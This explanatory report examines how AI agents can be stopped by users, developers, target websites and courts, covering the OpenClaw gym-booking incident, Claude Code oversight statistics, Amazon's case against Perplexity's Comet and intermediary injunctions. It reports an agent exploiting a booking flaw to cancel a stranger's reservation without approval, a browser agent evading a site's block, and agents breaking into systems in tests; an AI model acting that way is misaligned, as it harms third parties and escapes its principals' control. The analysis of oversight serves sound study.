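OpenClaw also had a way to stop a task by chat. The program aborted the task when it received one of certain exact messages, without relying on the model. Yue's wording was apparently not on the list. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and that allowed extra exclamation marks. OpenClaw now also lists "stop don't do anything" in its help pages, so three of Yue's four messages would abort a task today. But the phrase still has to be the whole message, so someone who typed "stop deleting my email" would probably be relying on the model again.

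### A stranger's place on the waiting list

In the second case, the user learned what the agent had done too late to stop it. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported on 10 August 2026 that a man named Andrew, who works for a company selling AI products, had asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him a gym class. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* places the gym in Melbourne.

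The agent discovered that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that, to test whether it could cancel other people's reservations, it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third.

Accounts differ on whether the cancellation came before or after Andrew's question, which affects how far he prompted it. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, which relies on the ABC, puts the cancellation before the question, while Axios and AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security organisation, put it after. In both versions, he had not approved the cancellation, and a single request to the booking system completed it.

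Andrew told the agent to undo the change, and it replied that it could not. The booking software checked a user's identity before letting them reserve a class or join a waiting list, but not before they cancelled, so the agent could remove the stranger but not put them back. The stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the list.

The gym or its software supplier could presumably have restored the person's place on the list. Andrew had the agent write to the supplier about the flaw, which may have protected other customers, but The Next Web found no sign that anyone had contacted the person who lost out. Andrew knew what had happened only because the agent told him. Otherwise, he would have seen himself move up the list and had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

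Anthropic apparently played no part in stopping the agent, and it did not respond to the ABC's questions. It had the technical means to do so, and in April it had cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw altogether because of the cost of serving them. But to prevent this cancellation, it would have had to recognise one improper gym booking request among its customers' ordinary traffic.

ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, responded by advising people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review and approve what they do. But booking a gym class looks low-risk, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* questions how Andrew could have been more responsible. The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted by The Next Web, objects that Andrew asked to jump a queue when the software had no legitimate way to do it. That is a fair criticism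 of Andrew's second request, but not of his first, which had already led the agent to exploit a flaw.

The technology writer Graham Barlow now ends his prompts by telling agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This is easy to do, but Yue had given a similar instruction. Requiring approval for each booking or cancellation would have been safer, as long as the request showed whose booking it was and Andrew read it.

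### How closely people supervise

The best measurements of how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's records of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how often users approved actions automatically and how often they interrupted the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) adds newer figures and an experiment.

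| What Anthropic measured | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions | February 2026 |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% for users with around 10 sessions; about 9% for experienced users | February 2026 |
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% | August 2026 |
| Sessions that started with permission requests switched off | 25% | August 2026 |
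| Dangerous commands that paid testers refused | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) | August 2026 |

A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The reasons users interrupt only partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some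 of the corrections may have prevented harm, but preventing harm is not a separate category among the common reasons. An interruption also comes too late if the harmful command has already run.

Approving each step should avoid that problem, but the August experiment suggests that people do it badly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

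The testers added almost nothing to the classifier. It blocked 937 commands, and they refused only six that it had let through, so together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The testers were working in a practice environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also benefits commercially when users let its agent run for longer. But neither of these easily explains the steep fall during a session, which fits the 97% approval rate in ordinary use.

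People may oversee an agent better when it asks for approval less often and about larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that they were reading the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because they may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but notes that auto mode's classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic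 still recommends that users review Claude's actions for important changes to live systems.

Coding is also unusually easy to supervise, because programmers can often read the commands and restore earlier versions of their files. Anthropic's February study included 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and individuals had built on Claude. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications too, and Anthropic could not see what happened outside its service, so it would have had trouble telling, for example, whether a cancelled booking belonged to the user or to a stranger.

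### Stop controls in products

A person watching an agent still needs a working control to stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of them. Four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) could act on their own but had no documented way to stop them. Some business products only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A shop using such a product to run separate agents for deliveries and refunds would have to stop both if one went wrong.

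Five of the 30 products, including the browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users little chance to step in while a task was running. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only warned users who reached a usage limit.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the controls, so they may have missed undocumented stop buttons or counted ones that don't work. Only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments on their entries. Khan tested agent-building frameworks and found that none reliably prevented further actions after a stop, which is a reason to expect some of the 20 to fail.

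### What to expect of a user

The user is arguably the natural supervisor, because nobody else knows as well what the agent is supposed to do. Yue recognised the mistake at once, while Meta, Anthropic or an email company would have seen someone clearing out an inbox. Users can also withdraw the credentials they gave the agent. But people delegate tasks so that they can do something else, and an agent can finish before its user checks on it. Business users have the same difficulty, as PocketOS found when it lost its database in nine seconds.

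IMDA's working group describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who tells her agent to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight. She has instructed it to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. The document with her details is offline for maintenance, so the agent hacks the company that stores it and exposes other customers' data. The approval requirement fails because Alice is not there to be asked. In its written reasoning, the agent recognises that it would normally consult her, but notes that she is asleep and the class may fill up.

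For a general-purpose agent sold to the public, the group proposed judging Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would likely do. Reasonable precautions might include instructing the agent to ask first, as she did, and monitoring its work. But the group questioned how much monitoring the law should expect. An agent that might do something unexpected at any moment would need constant attention, and the burden would grow with each task she gave it. Watching a 45-minute task from start to finish would also take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

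Yue and Andrew both work in AI, so they probably knew more than the proposed standard assumes. A reasonable non-technical user in Yue's position might well have kept sending messages, because most people expect a chat assistant to understand "stop". Blaming that person for not knowing how to kill a process would be harsh when the product could have had an obvious stop button.

The group also discussed whether to treat Alice as a deployer, since she set the agent's goals and limits, but generally preferred to treat her as a user. A company had built Alice's agent and supplied it to her. Andrew and Yue had no such supplier, which strengthens the case for holding them to a deployer's standard. But someone who installs OpenClaw by following an online guide gets a deployer's controls without learning how to use them. IMDA notes that courts could adjust the standard to the person, as they do for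 executive and non-executive company directors. A court could then expect Yue to restrict her agent's permissions in advance, and expect less of a neighbour who copied her setup.

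## Can the target of an agent's actions shut it out?

A website's owner can shut out an agent without help from the agent's developer, deployer or user, but must first distinguish it from human visitors. Shutting it out protects only that website. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents in July 2026 while they were still running on OpenAI's servers. Scott Shambaugh could reject an agent's code, but he could not stop it from publishing an attack on him elsewhere.

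Website owners can also ask a court to block an agent. In August 2026 a US appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in using anti-hacking law against a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. Website owners in Amazon's position therefore depend more on their own technical measures and on contracts.

### What a target can do

| Measure | What the target must know first | How the agent may continue | Honest users it affects |
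|---|---|---|---|
| Block the agent's software or internet address | A feature that sets the agent apart from other visitors | Under another label or from another address | People who share that software or address |
| End its session | Which login the agent is using | By logging in again | The customer, who also has to log in again |
| Limit its rate | Nothing about the agent, if the limit applies to everyone | Slowly | Busy customers |
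| Suspend the customer's account | Which customer the agent works for | Through another account | The customer, who loses all access |
| Complain to the operator | Who the operator is | As before, until the operator acts | None directly |

When a customer logs in, the website starts a session and sends the customer's browser a cookie, a unique string of characters. The browser returns the cookie with each request so that the customer doesn't have to enter the password again. If the website cancels the session, an agent that has only the cookie loses access at once, but an agent that also has the password can log in again and start a new one.

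Rate limits are useful because they work before anyone has recognised the agent. If the order-software company, a target in the furniture case, had accepted only two cancellations a minute from any one account, the agent would have cancelled 60 orders in half an hour instead of 600. Ordinary identity checks also work against both agents and people. If the Melbourne gym had checked identity before accepting cancellations, it would have protected the stranger's place on the waiting list, even if it didn't know that agents were visiting.

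### Amazon's attempts to keep Perplexity out

Amazon first tried complaining to Perplexity. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) recounts that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing orders for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms.

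In August 2025 Amazon found Perplexity's agent in the store again, this time in customers' own accounts. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet. Browsers send each website a label, the user-agent string, that names the software making the request. According to Kaba, Comet sent the label for Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon put up a technical block. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed it.

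Amazon objected that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, and that attackers could trick it into giving away customers' data. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity replied that Amazon was more interested in showing people adverts. Amazon may well have had both motives, since adverts are less likely to work on an agent that buys one item and leaves.

Amazon sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction to bar the Assistant from the store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August it vacated the order, and on 10 September it rejected Amazon's latest attempt to change the result, according to MediaPost's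 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The injunction therefore never kept the agent out, though Amazon's own block had done so for part of a day.

### How the agent worked

The court's decision depended on which computer did what. It drew on a description by McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, written for a digital rights group and four other organisations that supported Perplexity. If a customer asks the Assistant to find paper towels on Amazon, the following happens:

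1. Comet, running on the customer's computer, requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant, also on the customer's computer, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the customer's request.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step, such as opening a product page, and send an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends Amazon a new request.
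5. The cycle repeats until the task is finished.

Amazon receives requests from the customer's own computer, with the customer's cookie, and never from Perplexity's servers. Blocking the internet addresses of those servers would therefore have achieved nothing. Amazon could look for patterns of clicking that seem automated, or suspend the customer.

### Why the court held that the user accesses Amazon

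The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" as a person, which in law includes a company, so the Assistant itself cannot violate the Act. The court then had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer was using the Assistant to access Amazon.

The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021 that accessing a computer means entering it. Only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the appeals court held that these activities "by themselves" did not amount to entry. Judge Milan Smith concluded, in a passage quoted by Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

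Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the same court. Power offered to combine people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook blocked Power and sent it a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued with its users' permission, and the court held it liable. Amazon had also put up a block and sent a letter. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the cases differ because Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

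The court was also concerned about customers, because the Act carries criminal penalties. If Perplexity's access were illegal, a person who had asked it to buy paper towels might be guilty of helping. Courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and this court doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason as its federal claim. The Californian law defines access more broadly, but it too applies to the person who gains access or causes it.

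Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges thought that customers who had a poor experience would blame the Assistant they had chosen, and they found the evidence of a security risk limited. The agent in this dispute bought what people asked for, but a court might be more willing to act against an agent that was destroying data.

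### The party with the switch

Perplexity could stop the Assistant more easily than anyone else. The Assistant needs instructions from Perplexity's servers to continue, so Perplexity could interrupt one purchase or keep the agent off Amazon for every customer. A customer could close the browser, but that would stop only their own agent. Amazon had to recognise the agent before blocking it, and Perplexity had made this harder. Perplexity also had the most control, because it designed the Assistant and decided how Comet identified itself, while the customer chose only the task.

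The court did not have to consider who could stop the agent, because liability under the Act depends on who entered the computer. Amazon was therefore unlikely to be able to use the Act to make Perplexity stop the agent, even though Perplexity could easily have done so.

Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, as the court noted in a footnote. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) cites the networking site LinkedIn, which failed to show that hiQ, a company collecting its public data, was probably breaking the same Act. LinkedIn later won under its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. But hiQ had itself broken the agreement, while Amazon would have to show that its terms bind Perplexity and not only Perplexity's customers.

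If it could not, Amazon could enforce the terms against the customers by suspending their accounts or suing them. Suspension would stop the agent, but Amazon would also lose sales. Techdirt expects fear of a public backlash to discourage lawsuits, but warns that a threatening letter might be enough to make people give up their agents.

The ruling could also influence how companies build agents. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises them to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents visit. Running an agent on the customer's computer is therefore legally safer for the deployer, but often makes the agent harder for the deployer to stop. Perplexity could still stop Comet because Comet depends on Perplexity's servers for instructions. A deployer that also put the model on the customer's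 computer might have no way to stop the agent.

### What the court left open

The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. The case continues in the lower court. The ruling covers two statutes and does not settle whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm. Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

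He also left open whether a company could control its agent enough to count as the one entering a website. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) predicts that this question will matter more as agents become more autonomous. Cooley thinks that greater autonomy, or direct contact between the company's servers and the website, could change the result. The earlier Perplexity service, which ordered through accounts that Perplexity managed, might have been such a case.

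Techdirt does not think the ruling should reassure OpenAI or Anthropic about tests in which their own agents broke into other companies' systems. No customer had directed those agents, so a court could not treat a customer as the person gaining access. A claimant or prosecutor would still have to prove the company intended the access, which would be difficult if its staff did not know the agent had escaped.

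### Should a website be able to refuse an agent?

The main argument for the ruling is that people should be free to choose the software they use to browse the web. McSherry and colleagues object to giving companies a veto over how the public reads pages that are open to everyone, as most of Amazon's are. They also point out that Comet stores login cookies the same way Chrome and Firefox do. A broad reading of the Act could also threaten tools used for journalism and research. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that rely on volunteers' accounts.

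Amazon's best reply concerns customers who never mention Amazon. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon describes a user who asks only for paper towels. Perplexity's system then chooses Amazon, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon argues that because Perplexity made all the decisions, the user cannot be the one who accessed the store. This is a problem for the court's reasoning, which works best when the customer has named the website. But accepting Amazon's argument could make Perplexity a hacker whenever a customer lets the agent choose the shop, even if the customer has an account there and is happy with the purchase.

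In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, accepts that website operators need the power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more of it than they need. A rule that let websites exclude agents only for causing harm would avoid some of this overreach. But websites would then have to show harm, and a target under attack does not have time to do that.

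### Agent identifiers

Websites could act more precisely if they knew which visitors were agents and who was responsible for them. The user-agent string is unreliable because any program can copy Chrome's. Even an accurate string usually names only the software.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving individual running copies of an AI system identifiers that others could use to look up information about them. In an emergency, the most useful information would be who is responsible for the agent and how to contact someone with the authority to stop it.

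If the furniture agent carried such an identifier, the order-software company could block that one agent when the company saw 20 cancellations a minute, without logging out the shop's staff. The block would work only in the company's own software, but the company could then phone the deployer, which could stop the agent everywhere, including on websites whose operators had noticed nothing.

By late 2026, companies had adopted parts of this idea. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests. OpenAI makes the signature with a secret key, and websites can check it with a published key, so an impostor cannot simply copy the label. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, has a working group on a common method for signing requests. Such a signature shows which company sent the request, but it does not necessarily show which customer gave the task or whom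 to contact in an emergency.

Some websites require identification by contract, as Amazon does in its Conditions of Use. No general law in the US or the EU seems to require an agent to identify its operator to a website. The AI Act has a rule about telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't apply when an agent deals only with an online shop's server.

Identifiers do little against an operator who leaves them out. A signature proves who sent a request, but an unsigned request from an agent can look just like one from a human customer. If Amazon refused all unsigned requests, it would turn away nearly everyone who shops there, and to refuse only those from agents, it would still have to detect which ones they were. Criminals have a reason to omit an identifier or steal someone else's, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials.

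Legitimate companies may also leave out identifiers. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon wants shopping agents to "operate openly" and to respect a store's decision not to deal with them, so a company that identifies its agent risks losing access. More companies would probably identify their agents if websites offered something in return, such as higher rate limits, and used the identifier to stop agents that misbehave rather than to exclude competitors.

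## When do courts order an innocent intermediary to stop a harm, and does it work?

A website can block an agent from its own pages, but to stop the agent elsewhere it may need help from a company that has done nothing wrong. Courts in Canada, the UK and the EU sometimes order such a company to act because its service makes the harm possible. US courts are more reluctant. These orders have worked best against wrongdoers who could not easily replace the service they lost.

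The cases concern patents, counterfeit goods, piracy and bad reviews. No court seems to have ordered a model host, cloud company or credential issuer to stop an autonomous agent solely because the intermediary could. Applying the cases to agents is therefore an inference.

### Identifying the wrongdoer

The English rule comes from a dispute over furazolidone, a patented chemical compound. About 30 consignments entered the UK between 1960 and 1970 without a licence from the patent's owner, Norwich Pharmacal. The company could not find out who had imported them. The customs authorities had the importers' names but refused to disclose them.

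In *Norwich Pharmacal Company v Commissioners of Customs and Excise* (1973), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ordered customs to disclose each importer's name and address. Lord Reid reasoned that someone who innocently gets "mixed up" in another person's wrongdoing, and so makes it easier, may owe no damages but must help the victim by identifying the wrongdoer. Customs had controlled the goods, and the importers could not have obtained them until it released them.

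Lord Reid did not extend this duty to everyone with useful information. If a bystander notes the number plate of a car that has just hit someone, the victim cannot use this kind of order to get the number. The House of Lords also protected the people whose names customs would reveal, by holding that a court should order disclosure only if there is no substantial chance of injustice. Lord Reid was satisfied in this case because it was very unlikely that any of the imports were lawful. He also thought the victim might have to reimburse the intermediary's expenses.

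Norwich first asked for the importers' names in June 1967 and won an order for them in June 1973. The order allowed the company to sue the importers, who might then have to stop, but did not itself stop any imports. A victim of an agent whose operator is anonymous might need an order like this before anyone could work out what else to ask for.

### Removing a company from search results

In Canada, a court went further and ordered an innocent company to stop providing a service. Equustek, a small technology firm in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of relabelling Equustek's products and using its trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and kept selling through its websites from an unknown location. Equustek could not get the companies hosting the websites to take them down, so in September 2012 it asked Google to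 remove them from its search results.

Google wanted Equustek to get a court order against Datalink first. Once Equustek had one, Google removed 345 individual pages from its search results, but Datalink moved the material to new pages on the same websites. Google had also limited the removals to google.ca, its Canadian site, while most of Datalink's sales were to customers abroad. Even a customer in Vancouver could find the pages by using another country's Google site.

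In June 2014 a judge gave Google 14 days to remove whole Datalink websites from its results worldwide. The country's highest court upheld this by seven votes to two, in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017). It applied the ordinary three-part test for a temporary injunction, an order that lasts until trial:

1. There must be a serious issue to be tried.
2. The claimant must face harm that money could not repair later.
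3. The balance of convenience must favour the order, which means weighing the harm of granting it against the harm of refusing it.

Google accepted the first two points and did not argue that removing the websites would be expensive or difficult. Both sides agreed that Datalink could not run a viable business without appearing in Google's results. The majority therefore called Google "the determinative player in allowing the harm to occur", although it did not accuse Google of wrongdoing.

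The two dissenting judges objected that the order was called temporary but was permanent in practice. Equustek had got more than it originally sued for and had little reason to go to trial, so they thought the court should have examined the evidence against Datalink more fully. They also doubted that the order was effective, since customers could still reach Datalink through other search engines, links and bookmarks.

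Datalink kept putting up new websites, and the trial court issued nine further orders to add them to the list. Google complied throughout, but no one has published a measurement of how much the removals reduced Datalink's sales.

Canadian courts do not routinely grant worldwide orders. The law firm Lenczner Slaght describes a later case in which a court refused to extend an injunction against Google beyond Canada. Unlike the Equustek order, which was temporary and concerned illegal sales, this injunction was permanent and affected freedom of expression. Google had also started automatically sending Canadian users to its Canadian search engine, which made a national order more effective.

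### Who pays for a block

In the UK, the luxury goods company Cartier and two other companies wanted internet providers to block websites selling counterfeits of their products. The five largest providers connected customers to the websites but did not host the websites or infringe the trade marks. The lower courts ordered the providers to block access to the websites and pay for the blocking.

Only costs were still in dispute when the case reached the UK Supreme Court. In *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018), the court unanimously held that the companies asking for the block should reimburse the providers' reasonable costs of carrying it out. The providers still had to pay the costs of the litigation because they had chosen to fight it as a test case.

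The UK Supreme Court held that a provider with no legal responsibility for the counterfeits had no duty to pay for removing them, even if it profited from internet traffic in general. It rejected the lower courts' view that it was fair for providers to pay in return for their protection from liability for what customers do online. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Lord Sumption stressed that trade mark owners seek these blocks in their "own commercial interest".

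The court left open whether hosting companies should get the same treatment, since they participate more in what their customers do. A cloud company that runs an agent would be closer to a host than to an internet provider. A company that hosts the model is even less like an internet provider, because its servers produce the agent's instructions. A court might therefore make either company pay some of the cost of stopping the agent.

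The rule in *Cartier* could make a court order too expensive for an ordinary victim. A luxury brand can treat the cost of a block as a business expense, but a customer waiting for one sofa would do better to ask for a refund. The order-software company might find a court order worth paying for if an agent was disrupting hundreds of shops.

### The European rule, and orders against DNS and VPN companies

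EU countries must allow copyright owners to seek an injunction against an intermediary whose service someone else uses to infringe copyright. This rule, Article 8(3) of the Copyright Directive of 2001, does not require the intermediary to be at fault. The directive's preamble explains that intermediaries are often "best placed to bring such infringing activities to an end". The court in *Equustek* reasoned the same way, choosing the party that could act.

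Article 8(3) covers only copyright and related rights, so it would help against an agent only if the agent was infringing those rights. UK law also has a special provision for copyright blocking, but 5RB's *Supreme Court win for ISPs in web-blocking costs case* explains that it doesn't cover trade marks, so Cartier had to rely on the courts' general power to grant injunctions. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that the Supreme Court based this power on English equity, the body of judge-made law behind injunctions, rather than on EU directives. An English court could therefore probably make a similar order to stop an agent from committing fraud or breaking into computers.

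European copyright owners have recently sought court orders against companies whose services help people get around website blocks. When someone types a website's name, the domain name system (DNS) finds the numeric address of its server. Internet providers often block a website by refusing to look up its name, but a customer can switch to a public DNS service. In May 2024 a Paris court ordered Google, Cloudflare and Cisco to block more than 100 pirate sports websites on their public DNS services. Cisco then withdrew its DNS service from France.

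A year later, the same court ordered five virtual private network (VPN) providers to block about 200 domains. A VPN sends a customer's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so the traffic appears to come from that computer and avoids blocks by the customer's own internet provider. The court had now issued orders against three kinds of company between viewers and pirate websites, though none of them supplied the pirated matches.

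Not every European court has gone that far. In 2023 an appeals court in Dresden rejected Sony Music's attempt to make Quad9, a non-profit DNS service in Switzerland, block a music piracy site. The year before, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held that a copyright owner must normally make reasonable efforts against the website's operator and host before asking an internet provider to block it. This requirement protects companies only distantly connected to the harm, but meeting it takes time that the victim of a fast-moving agent may not have.

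Italy has set the shortest deadline for blocking. Since 2024 its communications regulator, AGCOM, has run Piracy Shield, a system that requires internet providers to block reported streams within 30 minutes. That leaves very little time to check a block for mistakes. In October 2024 the system mistakenly blocked part of Google Drive, a file storage service with many innocent users.

### Why US courts do less

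A US injunction normally binds only the parties to a case, their employees and agents, and people who are in "active concert or participation" with them and have been told of the order. A company that sells a wrongdoer an ordinary service may not be bound. But in 2015, a federal court in New York held that an order against a copy of the music site Grooveshark also bound Cloudflare, which had continued to serve the copy after learning of the order.

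US law also has a version of the duty to assist. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a judge could order a phone company, which was not accused of anything, to help investigators record the numbers dialled from a suspect's phone. The decision rests on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to support their other work. The case concerned a criminal investigation, the burden on the company was small and the government paid the company, so the ruling would not automatically help a private victim.

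Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services a further defence: courts can't treat them as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Google used this defence after losing in Canada, when it asked a federal court in California to prevent Equustek from enforcing the Canadian order in the United States.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Google a preliminary injunction in its *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017). Judge Edward Davila reasoned that removing content is something publishers do, so penalizing Google for failing to remove links would treat it as the publisher of Datalink's websites. The Canadian order had been made because Google had the power to remove the links, but the California court found that Section 230 ruled out ordering Google to use that power. Equustek did not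 file an opposition, so the judge heard only Google's side.

The Canadian order remained in force in Canada. Google asked the British Columbia court to respect the US ruling, but the court replied that it could still give orders to companies under its jurisdiction, according to a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc*. A company that operates in both countries may therefore have to obey an order from one country's court that can't be enforced against it in the other country.

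*Hassell v. Bird* shows why US judges worry about binding people who were not parties to a lawsuit. Dawn Hassell, a lawyer, sued a former client over a negative review on Yelp, a business review website. The client did not defend the case, and Goldman (2018), in *The California Supreme Court Didn’t Ruin Section 230 (Today)*, doubts that Hassell properly notified her of it. Hassell won by default and obtained an order to remove the review. Yelp became involved only when it received a copy of that order, according to Justia's *Hassell v. Bird* (2018).

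California's Supreme Court ruled for Yelp by four votes to three, but no opinion had a majority, according to At the Lectern's *Divided Supreme Court overturns order requiring Yelp to remove negative review* (2018). Three of the four judges who sided with Yelp relied on Section 230, and the fourth relied on due process, the right to a fair hearing (Nair, *Fewer Remedies in Calif. For Targets Of Defamatory Reviews*, 2018). The decision therefore left the reach of Section 230 uncertain.

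The case for the fourth judge's approach is strong whatever one thinks of Section 230. Nobody had tested Hassell's evidence, and Yelp had no chance to question it before a court decided what it must do. A company could misuse the same procedure to shut down a competitor's agent by suing an anonymous operator who never appears in court and then presenting the default judgment to the agent's host.

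Section 230 may be less of an obstacle to an order to stop an agent. Shutting down a server or revoking a password is not obviously the same as removing someone else's content, and a court might treat a model's output as partly the content of the company running it. The limits on courts' power to bind people outside the lawsuit would still apply.

### Blocking one website, or 53

The best evidence on whether such orders work comes from piracy. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines three rounds of court-ordered blocking in the UK. In 2012, internet providers with 98% of the market blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They blocked 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014.

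For the 2014 blocks, the researchers had monthly records of website visits by 24,620 people, from three months before the blocks to three months after. Everyone faced the same blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group and instead compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users. If the blocks changed people's behaviour, the heavy users should have changed most. For the earlier rounds of blocks, the researchers had only averages for ten groups of users.

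Blocking The Pirate Bay did not increase the use of legal services. The site's users went to other piracy sites or used VPNs to get around the block. When providers blocked 53 sites, piracy fell, and affected users visited paid streaming services 7% to 12% more often. Blocking 19 sites had similar results.

The averages for the heaviest users show the difference.

| Average monthly visits per person | One site blocked, 2012: before → after | 53 sites blocked, 2014: before → after |
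|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | 231.2 → 11.7 | 84.7 → 15.6 |
| Other piracy sites | 95.6 → 114.6 | 179.2 → 62.1 |
| VPN sites | 0.6 → 1.7 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Paid streaming sites | 2.7 → 2.0 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

These figures exaggerate the effect on piracy, because people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next. This tendency would not explain why the same people began visiting paid services more often in 2014. But the 2014 column covers only 122 people, and the finding of a 7% to 12% increase comes from the whole panel.

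Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site. Most pirates already knew an alternative to The Pirate Bay. After 53 sites were blocked, fewer pirates knew an alternative they trusted, and some found it easier to subscribe to a legal service.

An earlier version of the study, by Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018), discloses that their research centre received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America. The film industry benefits from evidence that blocking works. But the researchers also reported that the Pirate Bay block failed, and Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that the centre guarantees his right to publish his results whether or not the studios like them.

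Other research that Danaher and colleagues review fits the same pattern. A Dutch block of The Pirate Bay had no lasting effect on piracy, and when the authorities closed Kino.to, a German site that only linked to pirated films, new linking sites replaced it. Closing Megaupload, which stored the files themselves, broke other sites' links to them and increased Hollywood studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%.

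An agent's server is more like Megaupload itself than a link to it, because if a host shuts the server down, the agent loses every route that depended on it. But an agent's program is much smaller than Megaupload's store of films, so the agent's operator could restore a copy much sooner.

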